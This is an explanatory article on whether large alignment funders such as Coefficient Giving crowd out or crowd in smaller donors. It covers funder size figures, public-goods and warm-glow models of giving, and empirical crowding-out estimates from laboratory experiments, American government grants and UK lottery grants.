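# Crowding out and coordination failure among alignment donors

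## Who pays for alignment research, and what does crowding out mean?

Alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, evaluation and policy. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Much of the rest depends on alignment donors, which are the foundations, funds and individuals that give to alignment and to closely related safety research and policy. Good Ventures gives far more than any other donor. It is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money comes from Facebook. Its main adviser is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

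When one donor is that large, the others have reason to consider what it will do before they give. They may give less because the large donor has already paid, which economists call crowding out, or they may follow its lead and give more, which is crowding in. Both ideas build on the concept of a public good.

### Alignment as a public good

A public good benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays for it. Economists usually identify one by asking whether anyone can keep non-payers from benefiting and whether one person's benefit leaves less for the next. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a paper on AI training data, applies both tests to the safety of AI systems. Nobody has to pay to benefit from a system that operates safely, and any number of people can benefit at once.

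Markets tend to undersupply safety research. A company pays for its own research, but many of the harms it might prevent would fall on outsiders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may therefore have too little incentive to invest. Exploratory research is at a further disadvantage because its costs come up front and many of its benefits go to others, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

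Donors fund alignment research that companies don't, but they face the same problem among themselves. Suppose a foundation pays for a study that shows how to catch one kind of dangerous behaviour in AI models. Every other donor who worries about AI then gets the result for free. Each donor wants the study done but would rather someone else paid for it.

The public-good label does not fit everywhere. A developer can keep a safety technique to itself, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* concedes that the temptation to free-ride depends on how much customers care about safe products. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats whether and how the framework helps with advanced AI as an open question. For donors, the weakest point is the phrase "whoever pays for it", because the payer matters in policy work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and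 Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that right-of-centre groups gain from having identifiably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from identifiably European ones. For these groups, a dollar from Good Ventures is a poor substitute for a dollar from such a donor. The assumption that a dollar is worth the same whoever gives it is therefore safer for technical research than for advocacy.

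### The funding gap

A funding gap is the additional money a project could use well in a given period. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, explains its calculation in *Top Charities' Room for More Funding*. It takes the amount a charity says it could use productively over the next three years and subtracts the money the charity has or that GiveWell projects it will have. A group that could use $5 million and can count on $3.5 million has a gap of $1.5 million.

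Both figures in the subtraction are uncertain. What counts as productive depends on the funder's standard, so one funder can see a large gap where another sees none. In the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, someone who has sometimes evaluated grants for another funder named five safety organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, replied that a group may have worthwhile uses for more money and still not meet his organisation's standard for funding. He added that a group's needs may also have grown since its last grant, and that his staff cannot look into every such claim every few months.

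The projected income is even less certain because it is a forecast of what other donors will do, so any estimate of a funding gap already includes a guess about crowding out.

### One project and two donors

Suppose a research project needs $100,000 and two donors like it, a foundation and a software engineer with savings. Acting independently, the foundation would give $20,000 and the engineer $40,000, leaving the project $40,000 short. If the foundation doubles its gift to $40,000, the project's total funding depends on how the engineer responds.

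Suppose a donor plans to give a project $40,000, and a foundation then raises its own gift from $20,000 to $40,000. If she still gives $40,000, the project has $80,000 and there is no crowding out. The crowding-out rate is the number of cents that other donors withdraw for each extra dollar one donor gives. If she cuts her gift to $30,000, she withdraws $10,000 in response to an extra $20,000, so the rate is 50 cents. If she cuts it to $20,000, the rate is 100 cents and the project has $60,000, the same as if the foundation had not raised its gift. The simplest economic model of giving predicts an outcome close to this one. She might also take the foundation's larger gift as a sign of quality and raise her own to $50,000. This is crowding in, and the rate is minus 50 cents.

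If the crowding-out rate is *c*, expressed as a fraction of a dollar, an extra gift of *g* raises the project's income by (1 − *c*) × *g*. When *c* is 0.5, the foundation's $20,000 buys $10,000 of additional research on this project.

The rate compares what the engineer gave with what she would have given if the foundation had not donated. Nobody observes that second amount, which is much of the reason crowding out is hard to measure. If she lost her job in the same month, her gift would have fallen anyway, and the foundation would have crowded out nothing.

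Offsetting is narrower than crowding out. It happens when a funder cuts its own grant because someone else gave, and many writers on effective giving call it "funging", from "fungible". The engineer is offsetting when she reduces her gift because she has heard about the foundation's. Large funders can also offset small ones. Suppose the foundation had planned to fill the project's whole funding gap, but the engineer gave an extra $20,000 first. The foundation could then give the project $20,000 less and spend that money on its next-best grant, so her extra gift would in effect fund that grant. Crowding out can also happen without offsetting, for instance if the project stops asking the engineer for money once it receives the foundation's grant.

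A coordination failure is an outcome that all the donors would have avoided had they been able to agree. Suppose the foundation and the engineer would each pay $50,000 for the project, but each expects the other to cover the full cost. Neither gives, and the project does not go ahead. Coordination can also fail if each sends $100,000 without telling the other, because the project then has twice what it can use.

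Crowding out and coordination failure are different, though in both a donor gives less because of another donor. In crowding out, the donor is responding to money already given, as when an engineer cuts her gift to a project after a foundation has funded it. If the project then has all the money it needs, her decision to move on is good coordination. Coordination fails when she holds back because she expects a gift that never arrives.

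### One project, the whole field, or all giving

The amount of crowding out depends on whether one measures giving to a single project, to alignment research as a whole, or to all charities. In the earlier example, the engineer withdrew $20,000 after the foundation added $20,000. She might send $14,000 of it to a different alignment project and $4,000 to a malaria charity, and keep the remaining $2,000.

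The crowding-out rate is 100 cents on the dollar for the original project, 30 cents for alignment as a field, since the engineer's giving to alignment fell by $6,000, and 10 cents for all charitable giving. All three rates describe the same event equally correctly. The project's director cares about the first. A donor who wants more alignment research of any kind should care about the second, and about whether the engineer's new choice is as good as her old one. The third matters mainly to people who study philanthropy as a whole.

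Crowding in can shrink in the same way. If the foundation's gift had prompted the engineer to add $10,000 to the project, but she had taken that money from another alignment group, there would be crowding in for the project but not for the field as a whole. If the foundation itself took its extra $20,000 from a grant to another alignment group, no new money entered the field, so there is no field-level rate to measure.

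A recent example comes from global health, though it isn't evidence of how alignment donors behave. On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which evaluates charities and makes grants. The gift replaced an earlier commitment of $175 million for the year, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. In the discussion of another post, *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, one commenter argued that the money covered most or all of what GiveWell expected to grant in 2026, so its other donors could support something else in global health and return the following year. If they all did this, the gift would crowd out other donations to GiveWell without reducing other donors' total giving to global health. Someone replied that this assumed GiveWell's grantmaking was fixed, when further donations could lead to further grants. The disagreement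 is about whether GiveWell still has a funding gap. Leaving is sensible if the gap has closed, but otherwise the donors who leave take useful money with them.

### The funders and their size

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. The table gives the figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, and combines the five smallest funders.

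| Funder | What it is | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish foundation that pools donors' money | no figure | 100 |
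| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds with several funders | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent needs | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | Five smaller funders | about 17 | about 53 |

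Many of these numbers are best guesses. In August the same bulletin's estimate for Longview in 2026 was $350 million, calculated by doubling the first-half rise in a running total on Longview's website. The November estimate of $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is extrapolated from at least $130 million in grants that the Foundation was finalising in June, and by November it had not published a list of recipients. Its zero for 2025 covers only AI safety; that year it launched a $50 million fund for community nonprofits, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare.

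The largest entry is better supported. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds. In a September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving uses a somewhat different boundary, counting its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. These came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone.

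Some money appears in the table twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund does not think the overlap changes the broad picture. It matters more for crowding out that the table shows who distributes the money, which is not always who supplied it. Moskovitz, the largest donor, is providing $29 million of the roughly $64 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and also funds Lightcone Commons, so two rows that look like alternatives to him are partly his money.

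Subject to those defects, the rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from a little over 70 per cent to about 54 per cent. The other funders' combined total grows more than fivefold, although some of that growth is due to missing figures for 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes, more than doubled in 2025.

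The largest funder and the smaller ones grew together, but this does not establish crowding in, because they had common reasons to grow. Coefficient Giving says its expansion is urgent partly because of signs that transformative AI may arrive sooner than experts had expected, and other donors could see the same signs. Some of the new money also comes from the rising value of AI companies, which Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). We cannot tell from totals like these what the smaller donors would have given if Good Ventures had given less.

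The remaining questions are whether the large alignment funders displace smaller ones or draw them in, and whether good projects go unfunded because each funder expects another to pay.

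## In theory, does one donor's gift reduce what others give?

In the standard economic model of private giving, one donor's gift reduces what others give, in some circumstances dollar for dollar. The economist Peter Warr published the central result in 1983. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised it in 1986, in a paper that economists call BBV.

In the model, each person divides her income between her own consumption and a public good, such as a research project. She cares about how much she consumes and about the project's total funding, but not about who supplied it. She chooses her gift taking everyone else's as fixed. The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, the set of gifts at which nobody would want to change her own after seeing what the others give.

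### The neutrality theorem

Suppose two people give to the same project, and someone takes $10 from one and hands it to the other. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that the first person will cut her gift by $10 and the second will raise hers by $10, even if their tastes are quite different. The project's funding and everyone's consumption therefore stay the same.

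In the proof, a giver stops adding to her gift when another dollar of research is worth no more to her than another dollar of consumption. At given prices, this means that for any project total, there is only one level of consumption at which she is content. Her income equals that consumption plus her gift. If we add this up over all the givers, their combined income equals the project's total plus a sum of consumption levels that depends only on that total. The total therefore depends on the givers' combined income, however it is divided among them.

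The 1986 theorem requires that everyone affected by the transfer already gives, and that nobody loses more than she had been giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version of the theorem and show why. A person who gives nothing has no gift to cut, so a loss of income reduces her consumption instead. Warr's proof also requires that there be only one such public good and that donors care only about the total given. In one laboratory test, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, shifting income within groups left total contributions unchanged, as the theorem predicts, though individuals adjusted their contributions by less than it predicts.

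The theorem is about transfers between donors, but it also implies complete crowding out. If a government taxes each giver $10 and spends the money on the project, each giver cuts her gift by $10 and the project gains nothing. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list this result among the surprises that made BBV famous.

### Four donors and a foundation

A foundation differs from a tax because it brings money that the other donors never had. Suppose *n* donors each have an income *w*, and the foundation gives the project *F* whatever they do. A donor who gives *g* consumes *w* − *g*. The project's total funding, *G*, is *F* plus all the donors' gifts. Each donor chooses *g* to maximise

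ln(*w* − *g*) + ln(*G*).

The logarithms mean that each further dollar, whether of consumption or of research, is worth less than the one before. An extra dollar of consumption is worth 1/(*w* − *g*) to the donor, and an extra dollar of research is worth 1/*G*. She stops giving when the two are equal, which is when *w* − *g* = *G*. Her gift is therefore *w* − *G*. Adding up *n* such gifts and the foundation's money gives *G* = *n*(*w* − *G*) + *F*, and so

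*G* = (*nw* + *F*)/(*n* + 1).

When *F* is at most *w*, each donor gives (*w* − *F*)/(*n* + 1), which reaches zero when *F* equals *w*.

Suppose four donors have $100 each. Without the foundation, each gives $20 and the project has $80. If the foundation gives $50, each donor cuts her gift to $10 and the project has $90. If it gives $100, the donors stop giving and the project has $100. Up to that point, each foundation dollar displaces 80 cents of the donors' giving. Further dollars displace nothing, because the donors are already giving nothing.

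The rate is 80 cents rather than a full dollar because the foundation's gift makes the donors better off. In equilibrium each donor's consumption equals *G*, so the combined resources, *nw* + *F*, divide into *n* + 1 equal parts. Each additional dollar from the foundation adds 20 cents to the research and 20 cents to the consumption of each of the four donors. The research gets a smaller share as the number of donors grows, and with 99 donors the crowding-out rate is 99 cents.

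The same numbers illustrate the neutrality theorem. If there is no foundation and $10 moves from Ann to Bob, Ann gives $10, Bob gives $30, and the project still has $80. If $30 moves instead, the theorem no longer applies, because that is more than Ann had been giving. Ann then gives nothing, Bob gives $47.50, and the other two give $17.50 each. The greater inequality raises the project's total slightly, to $82.50.

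If the four donors could decide together, they would not choose any of these outcomes. Under a binding agreement, each would give $50, and all four would prefer the resulting $200 to the $80 they give separately. They give less when acting alone because each donor bears the whole cost of her gift and ignores its benefit to the other three.

The model describes ordinary charity badly. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that under the model, the fraction of people who give anything should shrink towards zero as the economy grows. But *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) reports that most American households give something each year, and that the average is nearly 2 per cent of income. Bernheim (1986) concluded that the problem was the assumption that donors care about their own gifts only because they add to the total.

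### Warm glow

James Andreoni dropped that assumption. In his model, a donor also gets some satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called warm glow. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, points out that guilt and social pressure can have the same effect. The foundation's dollar then no longer fully replaces her own, because she did not give it, even though it funds the same research.

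The table shows how much difference this makes by comparing donors with and without a small extra term, 0.1 × ln(*g*), in their objective. With the term, each donor maximises ln(*w* − *g*) + ln(*G*) + 0.1 × ln(*g*). *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) uses a function of this form. Each case again has four donors with $100 each.

| Foundation gives | Each donor gives, no warm glow | Project's total | Each donor gives, with warm glow | Project's total |
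|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $80 | $25.90 | $103.70 |
| $50 | $10 | $90 | $20.30 | $131.20 |
| $100 | $0 | $100 | $16.70 | $166.70 |
| $200 | $0 | $200 | $13.20 | $252.90 |

The foundation's first $50 now reduces other donors' giving by 45 cents per dollar instead of 80, and its next $50 reduces it by 29 cents per dollar. The rate falls because more funding makes research less urgent but doesn't lessen the warm glow of giving. Warm glow accounts for 29 per cent of a donor's reason to give her last dollar when the foundation gives nothing, and for half when the foundation gives $100.

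But warm glow can also raise the rate of crowding out. Between $100 and $200, each dollar from the foundation displaces about 14 cents from warm-glow donors and nothing from donors without warm glow, who have already stopped giving. Warm-glow donors each keep giving at least $9, however much the foundation gives.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that a single crowding-out rate is not enough to identify donors' motives. Suppose a tax of one dollar pays for one more dollar of charity, and a donor responds by cutting her gift by 80 cents. She may care mostly about the charity's work. Or she may care only about warm glow, give away 80 per cent of whatever she has, and now have a dollar less. If the extra dollar came from a foundation instead, the first donor would still cut her gift, but the second would not change hers.

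Which kind of donor funds alignment research is an open question. Many alignment donors try to choose grants by their expected results, and a donor who does this cares about the research, not about who gets credit for funding it. She would fit the first model better than the average donor to a local hospital does, and would be easier to crowd out. But these donors also enjoy giving, and some value the credit or influence that comes with funding a project.

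### Why the largest donor pays the most

So far the donors have had equal incomes. If one of them instead has $130 and the other three have $90 each, their combined income is still $400, so by the neutrality theorem the project still gets $80. The richer donor gives $50 and the others give $10 each. Her gift is larger by the full $40 difference in income, so all four have $80 left to spend on themselves.

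If incomes are more unequal, with one donor earning $190 and the other three $70 each, the smaller donors stop giving. The large donor then contributes the entire total of $95.

The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965 as the "exploitation of the great by the small". In his simplest case, which ignores income, one member of a group wants more of the public good than anyone else does (Olson 2008). That member buys as much as it would if it were paying alone. The others receive the same amount, which is already more than any of them would have paid for, so they buy none. Allowing for income makes the result less extreme, but the largest member still pays a disproportionate share. Olson found the pattern in military alliances and international organisations. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) trace the exploitation of rich countries by poor ones to Warr's neutrality theorem.

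Olson's hypothesis that the richest contributors bear a disproportionate share of the burden has empirical exceptions. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, respond with two variants, in which the burden falls on whoever cares most about the public good or whoever is most productive at supplying it. Good Ventures plausibly fits all three descriptions, since it is rich, cares a great deal about AI safety, and has an adviser with a large specialist staff.

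Still, if every donor gave the same fraction of her wealth to alignment, the richest would give the most, so Coefficient Giving's large share of the spending is not by itself a sign of exploitation. Olson claims that the richest donor gives a larger fraction than the others, and that the small donors give less as a result. Testing this would require knowing how much the small donors could afford to give and how much they care about alignment.

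### Fixed budgets and second choices

In all these examples, a donor who gives less to the project spends more on herself. This poorly describes someone who has pledged to give away a tenth of her income, or a foundation whose board has set a grants budget. When another funder pays for their favourite project, these donors move the money to their second choice. It is uncertain how many alignment donors budget this way, but the theory changes considerably for those who do.

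Suppose each of the four donors will give away exactly $20. They share a favourite project, with total funding *A*, and each has a second choice, with total funding *S*. Each donor maximises ln(*A*) + ln(*S*), so she moves money towards whichever project has less until the two totals are equal.

If all four have the same second choice, the $80 divides evenly and each project gets $40. If a foundation then gives the favourite $10, the donors move $5 to the second choice, and each project ends up with $45. Each dollar from the foundation crowds out 50 cents of the donors' giving to the favourite, but the donors still give $80 in total. They could not have done better by negotiating, because they all want the same thing and none of them gains by leaving the giving to the others.

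Now let the donors divide evenly among *k* different second choices, with each donor indifferent to the second choices of the others. Every second choice ends up with the same funding as the favourite, so the money divides into *k* + 1 equal parts. The favourite receives

*A* = (80 + *F*)/(*k* + 1),

and the crowding-out rate is *k*/(*k* + 1), as long as the donors are still giving to the favourite.

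| Different second choices | Favourite's funding, no foundation | With $10 from a foundation | Crowding-out rate | Funding the donors would agree on, no foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $45 | 50 cents | $40 |
| 2 | $26.70 | $30 | 67 cents | $40 |
| 4 | $16 | $18 | 80 cents | $40 |

The more the donors' second choices differ, the less they give to the project they all like best. When all four differ, the arithmetic is the same as in the original example, at a fifth of the scale, with each donor's pet project in place of her own consumption. A fixed budget therefore stops donors from keeping the money but doesn't stop free-riding, because each donor still has a reason to let the others pay for the shared favourite while she funds something that only she values. The problem goes away when the donors agree on a second choice.

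How much a foundation should mind the displacement depends on where the displaced money goes. In the case with two second choices, suppose one is another alignment project and the other is a malaria charity. The foundation's $10 adds $3.33 to each of the three. For each dollar it gives, crowding out is 67 cents for the favourite project, 33 cents for alignment as a field and zero for charity as a whole. If the foundation thinks a dollar for the other alignment project is worth 80 cents at the favourite, and puts no value on the malaria charity, each dollar it gives is worth 60 cents at the favourite. If the donors had all chosen the other alignment project as their second choice, each dollar would have been worth 90 cents.

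A similar worry came up among global health funders. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) discusses what would happen if Good Ventures offset individual donors' gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities. Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, thought the donors might turn to less effective charities. He expected this to take a couple of years, since people need time to realise that their gifts make no difference.

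When there are several projects, a donor who gives to more than one can also offset changes in what others give. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya in which one donor gives only to project A, another gives only to project B, and a third gives to both. If income moves from the first donor to the second, A loses money and B gains it. The third donor then shifts her own giving from B to A until both projects have their original totals. A foundation that supports most of the projects in a field could offset other donors' changes in the same way. If it adjusted fully, a small donor who moved $10,000 from one alignment project to another would change neither project's funding.

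The theory can also determine how much each project receives without determining who pays. In the case with one shared second choice, every donor could give $10 to each project, or two donors could fund the first project and two the second. Both arrangements work, but the donors have to know which one they are in.

### Few donors in close contact

In Warr's model, donors are too numerous and too small to consider one another's reactions. This assumption may fit the many individuals who give a few thousand dollars a year to AI safety, but not a dozen large funders whose staff know each other and often look at the same proposals.

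The assumption that each donor takes the others' gifts as fixed is the one that fails most clearly. In the original example of four donors with $100 each, suppose each believes that for every dollar she gives, the others will together withdraw 50 cents. She then expects her gift to buy half as much research, so each donor gives $11 and the project's total falls from $80 to $44. If each instead believes that her dollar will prompt the others to add 50 cents, the total rises to $109. The beliefs have these effects even if they are wrong. Faias and colleagues regard this change to the model as arbitrary, because there are good game-theoretic reasons to use the Nash equilibrium. Where its predictions fail, they would rather revise the model's account of what donors want and which social rules they follow. Alignment donors, though, have an obvious source for such beliefs, because a funder can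 announce whether it will offset other people's gifts.

The order of giving matters too. If two donors with $100 each choose at the same time, each gives $33 and the project gets $67. If one of them can commit first, her best move is to commit to giving nothing. The other then gives $50, so the project gets less. Ali nevertheless preferred that the large funder move first, because the others can then see how much remains for them to give. The two conclusions are compatible because Ali's large funder announces a definite contribution, which helps the others plan, whereas the first donor in the example announces that she will give nothing, which leaves the other to fund the project alone.

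Large funders also violate the assumption that prices are fixed. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails when contributors consider their own effect on prices. In a field with few experienced researchers, a funder of Good Ventures' size might well have to consider whether its grants raise salaries for everyone else's projects.

Information has a more mixed effect. Donors cannot respond to gifts they have not heard about, so a well-informed group should come closer to the model's predictions than the general public does. But other donors may also take a foundation's grant as evidence that a project is good, whereas the standard model assumes they already know this.

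Finally, the model excludes agreements between donors, which a small group can make. In Olson's example of an industry with two large firms, each notices what the other does, so they have a reason to bargain and can continue until they reach the best outcome for both. For the four donors, the project would get $200 instead of $80. In a group of a million, no member's decision noticeably affects anyone else, so there is nobody to bargain with. The large alignment funders are few enough to negotiate over who pays for what, although Olson warns that such arrangements usually take a long time to build. Small donors mostly can't take part, and have to guess what the large ones will do when deciding what to give.

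## How much crowding out has been measured?

Economists' estimates of crowding out range from below zero, meaning that a contribution attracts other donations (crowding in), to more than a dollar of other giving lost per dollar contributed. They come from laboratory experiments on students and from charities that receive public or lottery money, so they apply to alignment donors only by analogy. Much of the spread arises because experiments isolate donors' reactions to someone else's gift, while charities' accounts also reflect what the charities do after receiving the money.

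### Laboratory tests

In a typical experiment, participants receive some money and decide how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. In a second version, the experimenter first taxes them and pays the tax into the fund. Andreoni (1993) found in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* that participants cut their voluntary gifts by about 71 cents for each dollar of tax. Andreoni took this incomplete crowding out as evidence of warm glow.

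Later experiments produced different results. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues list another experiment that found crowding out of 90 cents per dollar of tax, and one that found either none or a full dollar, depending on how the experimenters described the tax.

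Their own experiment comes closer to the case of a foundation. They paired each of 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation would pay a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add any part of her $40 or $46. Nobody else was buying books for the child, so the foundation and the student determined the total.

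When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and students had $6 less to spend, as if they had paid a tax, they cut their own gifts by 97 cents per dollar of the increase. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, they cut them by 82 cents per dollar. A real foundation's gift is more like the case where students' own money stayed at $40, and there they cut their gifts by 64 cents per dollar at the low level and 42 cents at the high level. Most of the difference between the two cases arises because students gave roughly a third of a dollar less for each dollar of their own that they lost.

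The fall from 64 to 42 cents is what the warm-glow model predicts. The averages also conceal very different people. By the researchers' estimates, 37 of the students cared only about how many books the child got, 8 cared only about the act of giving, and 33 cared about both. (The other seven mostly gave everything or nothing, so their motives could not be estimated.)

Laboratory experiments probably overstate crowding out. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, point out that participants have few fellow donors and are told clearly how much the "government" has contributed, both of which strengthen crowding out. Outside the laboratory, donors know very little about the public money a charity receives. The experiments also include no charity that could change its behaviour.

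### Government grants and fundraising

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) separates donors' reaction to government grants from the charity's own reaction. It uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly in human services, with the rest in areas such as housing, food and community improvement. The average charity received about $905,000 a year in government grants and $787,000 in private donations, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

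Comparing grants with donations directly is misleading, because a hurricane or a popular cause attracts both public and private money. Without a correction for this, each grant dollar in Andreoni and Payne's data was associated with 2.5 cents more in donations. To correct for it, they used the seniority of House of Representatives members from the charity's state, which they assumed affects donations only through grants. From the variation in grants predicted by seniority alone, they estimated that each grant dollar reduced donations by 76 cents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34.

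They then split the 76-cent fall in donations into two parts. For each grant dollar, a charity spent 14 cents less on fundraising. A dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the cutback lost the charity 80 cents in donations. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving 4 cents more.

Andreoni and Payne's earlier paper, *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, also found, in different data, that charities cut back fundraising when they received grants. It covers 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations over 14 years. An extra $1,000 in grants reduced fundraising by $265 in the arts and $54 in social services.

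Nonprofit managers have reasons to cut fundraising when their charity receives a grant, even though fundraising returns more than five dollars for every dollar spent. They cannot legally keep any of the surplus, many regard fundraising as a necessary evil, and watchdogs mark charities down for spending too much on it. Donors may not know about the grant when they decide what to give, since the tax filings that disclose it come out later.

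The evidence that fundraising explains much of the crowding out is stronger than the evidence that it explains all of it. When Andreoni and Payne dropped one type of charity at a time, the total rate ranged from 55 to 77 cents, and fundraising always accounted for at least 80 per cent of it. Adding environmental charities, which they had left out of the main analysis, raised the rate to $1.26 and the donors' direct share to 28 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the seniority measure, which predicts grants only moderately well and in the opposite direction from what one would expect, with more senior delegations associated with smaller grants. The sample also excludes charities that never report fundraising, which have none to cut.

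The 76-cent rate applies to the individual charity. Someone who no longer hears from one food bank may give to another, and Andreoni and Payne acknowledge that some fundraising only moves gifts between charities, though they knew of no estimate of how much does. If half of the lost donations went to other charities, the rate for the whole sector would be 38 cents.

### A grantee with one dominant funder

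A hypothetical research group raises $300,000 a year from small donors, spends $40,000 a year on fundraising, and receives a new $200,000 foundation grant. If it behaved like the average charity in the American data, it would cut its fundraising spending by about $28,000 and lose about $151,000 in donations, leaving only about $77,000 more for research than before the grant. If it kept up its fundraising, it would have about $208,000 more.

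If the foundation then gives a second $200,000, that grant cannot displace as much as the first, because the group has only $12,000 of fundraising left to cut. Each further dollar displaces less as the foundation's share grows. A low crowding-out rate at a group that already depends on one funder is therefore weak evidence that the funder does no harm. The displacement may have happened years earlier, when the group stopped looking for other donors, or before it started looking.

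The dependence becomes expensive if the funder leaves. At the average American return on fundraising, raising $400,000 from other donors would cost about $71,000. A group with no mailing list, no fundraising staff and no history with other funders is unlikely to get the average return, and it would have to find the money just when its main income had stopped.

If the charity's own behaviour causes the displacement, a funder can do something about it. Andreoni and Payne suggest that a government could require grantees to keep up their fundraising, or to match part of a grant with new private donations. A foundation could do the same, or pay for a fundraiser. In a small field with a fixed set of donors, though, ten groups with ten fundraisers may mostly compete for the same gifts. Each group's fundraising would then make it more secure but use up the field's staff time.

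### Near misses in the UK lottery

The best comparison between charities that did and did not receive a grant comes from Britain. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) covers 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme between 2002 and early 2006. Assessors scored each proposal on seven criteria, and a committee then decided. About 61 per cent of applications succeeded, and the median grant was roughly £139,000, payable over up to three years.

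The committees did not follow the scores exactly, so at many meetings some rejected proposals had scored higher than some successful ones. Andreoni and colleagues compared the charities whose scores fell within this overlap, 1,892 with grants and 1,241 without. The two groups had similar scores, and their incomes had been growing at similar rates before the decision. The committees often chose between them for reasons such as wanting to balance grants between types of charity.

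The outcome is the charity's total income, including the grant, so a rise of 60p per pound granted means that 40p of other income was crowded out. The table gives the rise per pound granted for small charities (annual incomes of £10,000 to £100,000) and medium ones (£100,000 to £1 million).

| Charities compared | Increase over three years | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Small, all applicants | £0.88 | £1.01 |
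| Small, near misses only | £0.87 | £0.97 |
| Medium, all applicants | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| Medium, near misses only | £0.48 | £1.11 |

There is little sign of crowding out among small charities in any of these comparisons. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the grants did not crowd out other income overall, and see hints of crowding in among medium-sized charities. The comparison with near misses makes that crowding in doubtful. Over the three years in which the lottery was paying out, a medium-sized charity that narrowly won gained only 48p for each pound granted, a crowding-out rate of 52p, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain later recovered, but half of the five-year total comes from the last year, which is missing for every charity whose application came up after 2004 because the income data stop in 2008. The confidence interval for the five-year figure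 runs from about 20p to £2.

The study could not detect any effect of grants on the income of charities with incomes above £1 million. The median grant to the largest charities was less than 1 per cent of their income, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

These rates might be lower than the American ones for several reasons. Most of the lottery grants paid for new and separate activities, for which the charity might not have sought other money. The median grant to a small charity was also more than twice its annual income, so there was little existing income to displace. And a grant may have kept some charities alive, since, after the researchers allowed for other differences, winners were about 27 per cent less likely in any period to stop reporting their income. The study's main limitation is that it cannot show where the other income came from, so a gain in government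 contracts could hide a loss of donations.

### Why the averages disagree

De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined the results of earlier research. In experiments, donations fell by an average of 64 cents for each extra dollar of government support (95 per cent confidence interval: 58 to 70 cents). In all other data, they rose by an average of 6 cents. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and a third showed crowding in.

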